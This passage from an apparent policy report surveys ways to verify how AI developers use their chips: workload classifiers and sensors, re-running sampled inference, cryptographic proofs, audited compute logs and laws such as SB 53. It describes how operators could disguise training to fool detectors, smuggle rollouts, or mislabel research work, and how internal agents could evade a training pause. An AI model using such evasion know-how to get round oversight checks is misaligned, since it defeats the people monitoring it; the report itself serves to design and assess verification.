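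| Hardest disguises | 43 to 87% accuracy | 48 to 88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | At least 99.9% flagged, for the five disguises tested |

#### Disguise and false alarms

Classifiers can become much less accurate when an operator disguises training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier averaged 95.2% accuracy on disguises that were new to it, excluding those designed with knowledge of the classifier, but did much worse on the hardest cases. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught at least 99% of training under three of their four disguises. It did poorly on the fourth until they added a rule that looks for the parameter update.

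Kimpson's detector held up best, but Kimpson did not test it against an operator who adjusts the disguise in response. The model in those tests had 168 million parameters, about 1/2,400 as many as Meta's Llama 3 405B, and nobody has shown that the result holds for models that large.

Disguising a training run also slows it, by 28 to 69% for Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises. With those slowdowns, a run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 accelerators would take between five months and just over a year, instead of just under four months.

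False alarms are a bigger problem at the scale of a real site. If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips were secretly training, a detector with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates would correctly flag about 990 of them and wrongly flag about 3,000 others, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, the same site would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour, but that rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm.

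Inspectors could reduce the number of false alarms by looking for groups of connected chips that set off alarms together, since a large training run uses thousands of chips at once. They could also raise the alarm threshold, but they would then miss more training.

#### What the sensors leave open

None of the three methods distinguishes internal inference from customer serving. Rahman and Tajdari put all inference in one class, and Kimpson counts any work that reads prompts and generates answers as permitted. Generating rollouts is also inference, so a chip that does this all day for a training run elsewhere should pass as one serving customers.

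The sensors do improve the rest of the estimate. In the earlier example of a 200 MW site, an inspector with reliable chip sensors could check the assumption that 30 MW went to uses other than inference, but not how much of the other 170 MW served staff rather than customers.

### Checking that chips run only permitted models

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, defines inference-only verification as checks meant to establish that monitored chips only run permitted models. Governments could use such checks to support a coordinated pause on training. The developer would keep serving customers while inspectors confirmed that none of its monitored chips were training a new model.

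*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one way to check what the servers are running. Network taps copy the data that enters and leaves them. A simple device that both sides can inspect computes a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that will no longer match if anyone alters the record. Inspectors then choose records at random and re-run the work in an environment with no outside connection. If the permitted model doesn't produce the recorded output from the recorded input, something else was running.

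Because the developer commits to the records before it knows which ones inspectors will pick, a small sample goes a long way. If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of a data centre's records are false, inspectors who re-run the work in a random sample of 300 have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, whether the site produced a million records or a billion. If 0.1% are false, they need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. This assumes that re-running the work always exposes a false record. The check also covers only work that left a record, so inspectors need separate evidence that no chips were working outside the system.

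The limits on network speed described earlier can supply some of that evidence by making hidden training impractical. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes other measures. One is to erase the servers' memory every few minutes, before a developer could finish copying out a newly updated model. Another is to re-run enough output that less than 0.01% of the channel's capacity remains for smuggling out rollouts. The paper's guess is that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that work around any one of these measures, unless AI were rapidly speeding up their research.

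#### Proofs instead of re-runs

Cryptography may eventually replace some of the re-running. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced a given answer. The proof is a zkSNARK, a short certificate that anyone can check without seeing secret information such as the model's parameters. The most obvious use is to assure customers that the provider hasn't substituted a cheaper model, but Anthropic also mentions checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

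The *system overview* treats such proofs as a fallback, for use if they mature enough. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, judges that none of the technical tools is ready to deploy. On that view, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the data centres to reopen.

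#### What this check would pass

A developer's own agents pass an inference-only check as long as they use a permitted model. When inspectors re-run a request, the output matches whether the request came from a staff engineer or a customer. The roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform could therefore keep working at full speed through a verified pause on training. Cryptographic proofs have the same gap, because they show which model produced an answer but not who asked for it.

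This weakens the estimate that developers would need a year to work around the obstacles to training, since it assumes no rapid help from AI. Internal agents are the most likely source of such help. Lifland and colleagues also warn that companies might generate large amounts of training data during a pause and save it for later. This could happen even under a rule that reserves all computing for customers, and an inference-only check would leave much more room for it.

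The check is more useful when the rule concerns a particular model. If a government bans a new model for everybody, the model isn't on the permitted list, and a re-run with a permitted model should produce different output. The check could therefore help an inspector enforce a uniform delay, which covers customers as well as staff and requires knowing which model is running. It could also catch a version that only staff use, such as one that complies with any request, because different parameters produce different output even though they draw about the same power. But if customers may use a model and staff may not, the model is on the permitted list and a re-run can't expose the breach.

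#### Lui's caution

Lui argues against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification, though she thinks the work is worth continuing. The alternative is training verification, which checks that any training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations. Lui says this is arguably more technically demanding, but it would allow some training to continue.

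That difference affects which agreements governments can make. If only an inference check is available, any training on monitored chips counts as a breach, so the agreement has to ban training or leave it unverified. Companies and states that would accept a limit on training might refuse a ban.

During a ban on training, agents running permitted models internally could still help researchers design better algorithms. Delaying training runs without slowing this work would create what Lifland calls a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements that could produce a sudden burst of progress once training resumes. Somebody could also steal the improvements in the meantime. An agreement that aimed to slow research as well would need a way to measure how much of the permitted inference served research, and inference-only checks don't provide one.

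### Auditing the developer's own log

Dean and Larsen propose verified compute allocation disclosure, audited reports of how developers use their chips. The proposal starts from the records that contain this information. Each entry for inference would give the user's key or login, the model, the time window, the GPU-hours used and whether the output later feeds into training.

The log would also link workloads to each other. An entry for a coding agent's internal inference would point to any AI research jobs the agent launched, and each job's entry would point back to the agent. An auditor could start with a suspicious training job, find the coding agent behind it, and then find the account the agent was using, which they could not do with a meter or network tap.

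The developer would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as equivalent hours on an H100. A mix of AI tools and human reviewers would classify each job by whether it helped make models more powerful, and the developer would estimate how much of its capacity sat idle. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the result every two weeks, with the method, the conversion rates between chips, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

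They also want developers to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that supposedly do little to advance capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a fifth of the computing in that category were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would almost certainly include a mislabelled project. If a twentieth were, the chance would be about 79%. Because developers would write the descriptions themselves, somebody would still have to compare them with the code.

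#### What auditors need

Lifland divides the auditor's task into two parts: confirming that the chips the auditor can see do what the developer reports, and confirming that the developer has no others. The second part requires a full inventory of the developer's machines, including those it rents. A company such as Anthropic, which uses four kinds of chips across several cloud providers, can't supply that inventory from one building. Auditors would have to compare the company's list with supplier and host records, then visit a sample of sites.

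The auditors also need testable account records. Lifland and colleagues want auditors with the access of a privileged employee to check that the inference a company reports as serving customers really does. The auditors could sample customer keys at random, favouring heavily used ones, and look for a contract, a payment and a real organisation behind each. They could also compare the tokens the log attributes to paying customers with the tokens the company billed. Free accounts would be harder to test because there is no payment to trace.

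Physical checks can support much of the log, but not the entry that matters most for internal use:

| Entry in the log | Independent ways to test it |
|---|---|
| Chips and hours used | Inventory, supplier records, power readings |
| Training or inference | Chip sensors, network limits |
| Model | Re-running a sample of requests, cryptographic proofs |
| User or key | Contracts, payments, staff records, interviews |
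| Whether the output feeds into training | Training datasets and code |

Even a correct key may not show what the work was for. To enforce a limit on the models that companies can use for AI research, auditors would have to look at what a model did and decide whether it counts as helping with that research. Lifland and colleagues think this is doable with some iteration. Auditors would find it hardest to classify work for customers whose requests the developer has promised not to keep, because they would have an account name and a token count but no text.

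#### Doubts about the audit

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic audit is strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies much more reason to cheat. The risks they list include deception by executives and conspiracies that the company's leaders don't know about. They also worry that a company might distort its report without lying outright, by moving work to outside computing that the report doesn't cover or by classifying research on more powerful models as something else. They recommend that companies state in their reports that they do neither.

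Dean and Larsen argue that additional measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6%, even if the company were under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, the error for the developer with 1,000,000 accelerators in the earlier example would be 60,000 accelerators, a third of the ±180,000 error in the outsider's residual estimate. That is still about five times the highest earlier estimate for the agents on Anthropic's main platform.

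The same error of 6 percentage points is larger relative to the limits that Dean and Larsen have in mind. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by a year. A company that reported 15% could really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. The 6-point figure is also a forecast, because nobody has yet carried out the audit.

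### Staff, reviewers and the law

Staff interviews can test the user entry in a way that sensors can't. Lifland and colleagues suggest that whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough to verify how a company divides its computing if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. They would still prefer auditors with extensive access. A rule that caps total use would need someone to add up that use.

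In a voluntary review of Anthropic in October 2026, METR assessed how much AI speeds up the company's research, not how many chips its internal agents occupy. The two are only loosely related, because a few well-used agents could speed up research more than many poorly used ones.

Such reviews also depend on the developers' cooperation, and sometimes on their money. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that METR used $400,000 worth of tokens, on credits OpenAI paid for, investigating a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California passed a bill, SB 813, under which the state would certify independent verifiers by 2028. Certification could set standards for independence, but on that timetable it would come too late for a pause in 2027.

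#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. Their published safety frameworks must also explain how they manage that risk. A developer could meet both requirements without stating how much computing its agents use or which staff use them, and no independent party has to check the summaries.

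The law protects employees who report serious dangers, but the protection is written for those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed colleagues using a forbidden model might not qualify.

The definition of a frontier model may leave a larger gap. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 training operations, including reinforcement learning and later modifications. According to Kaplan, most Claude models of 2026 fall below it. Unless the state changes the threshold, the duties on internal use may not apply to some of the models that do the most internal work.

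*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published a year after California passed SB 53, argues that how the state implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first put their computing disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires, then move them as soon as possible to a channel with real liability for false statements, such as financial reports.

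#### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, has the nearest deadline. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

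An outside auditor is well placed to examine account records, but the commitments that Reuters described include neither a figure for internal use nor a test of the accounts behind it. The January standards could add both. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) already includes a model's uses at inference time and the size of a developer's inference and training capacity among the claims that could be verified. If the standards deal only with safety procedures, auditors could do everything the Accord requires without examining the usage log.
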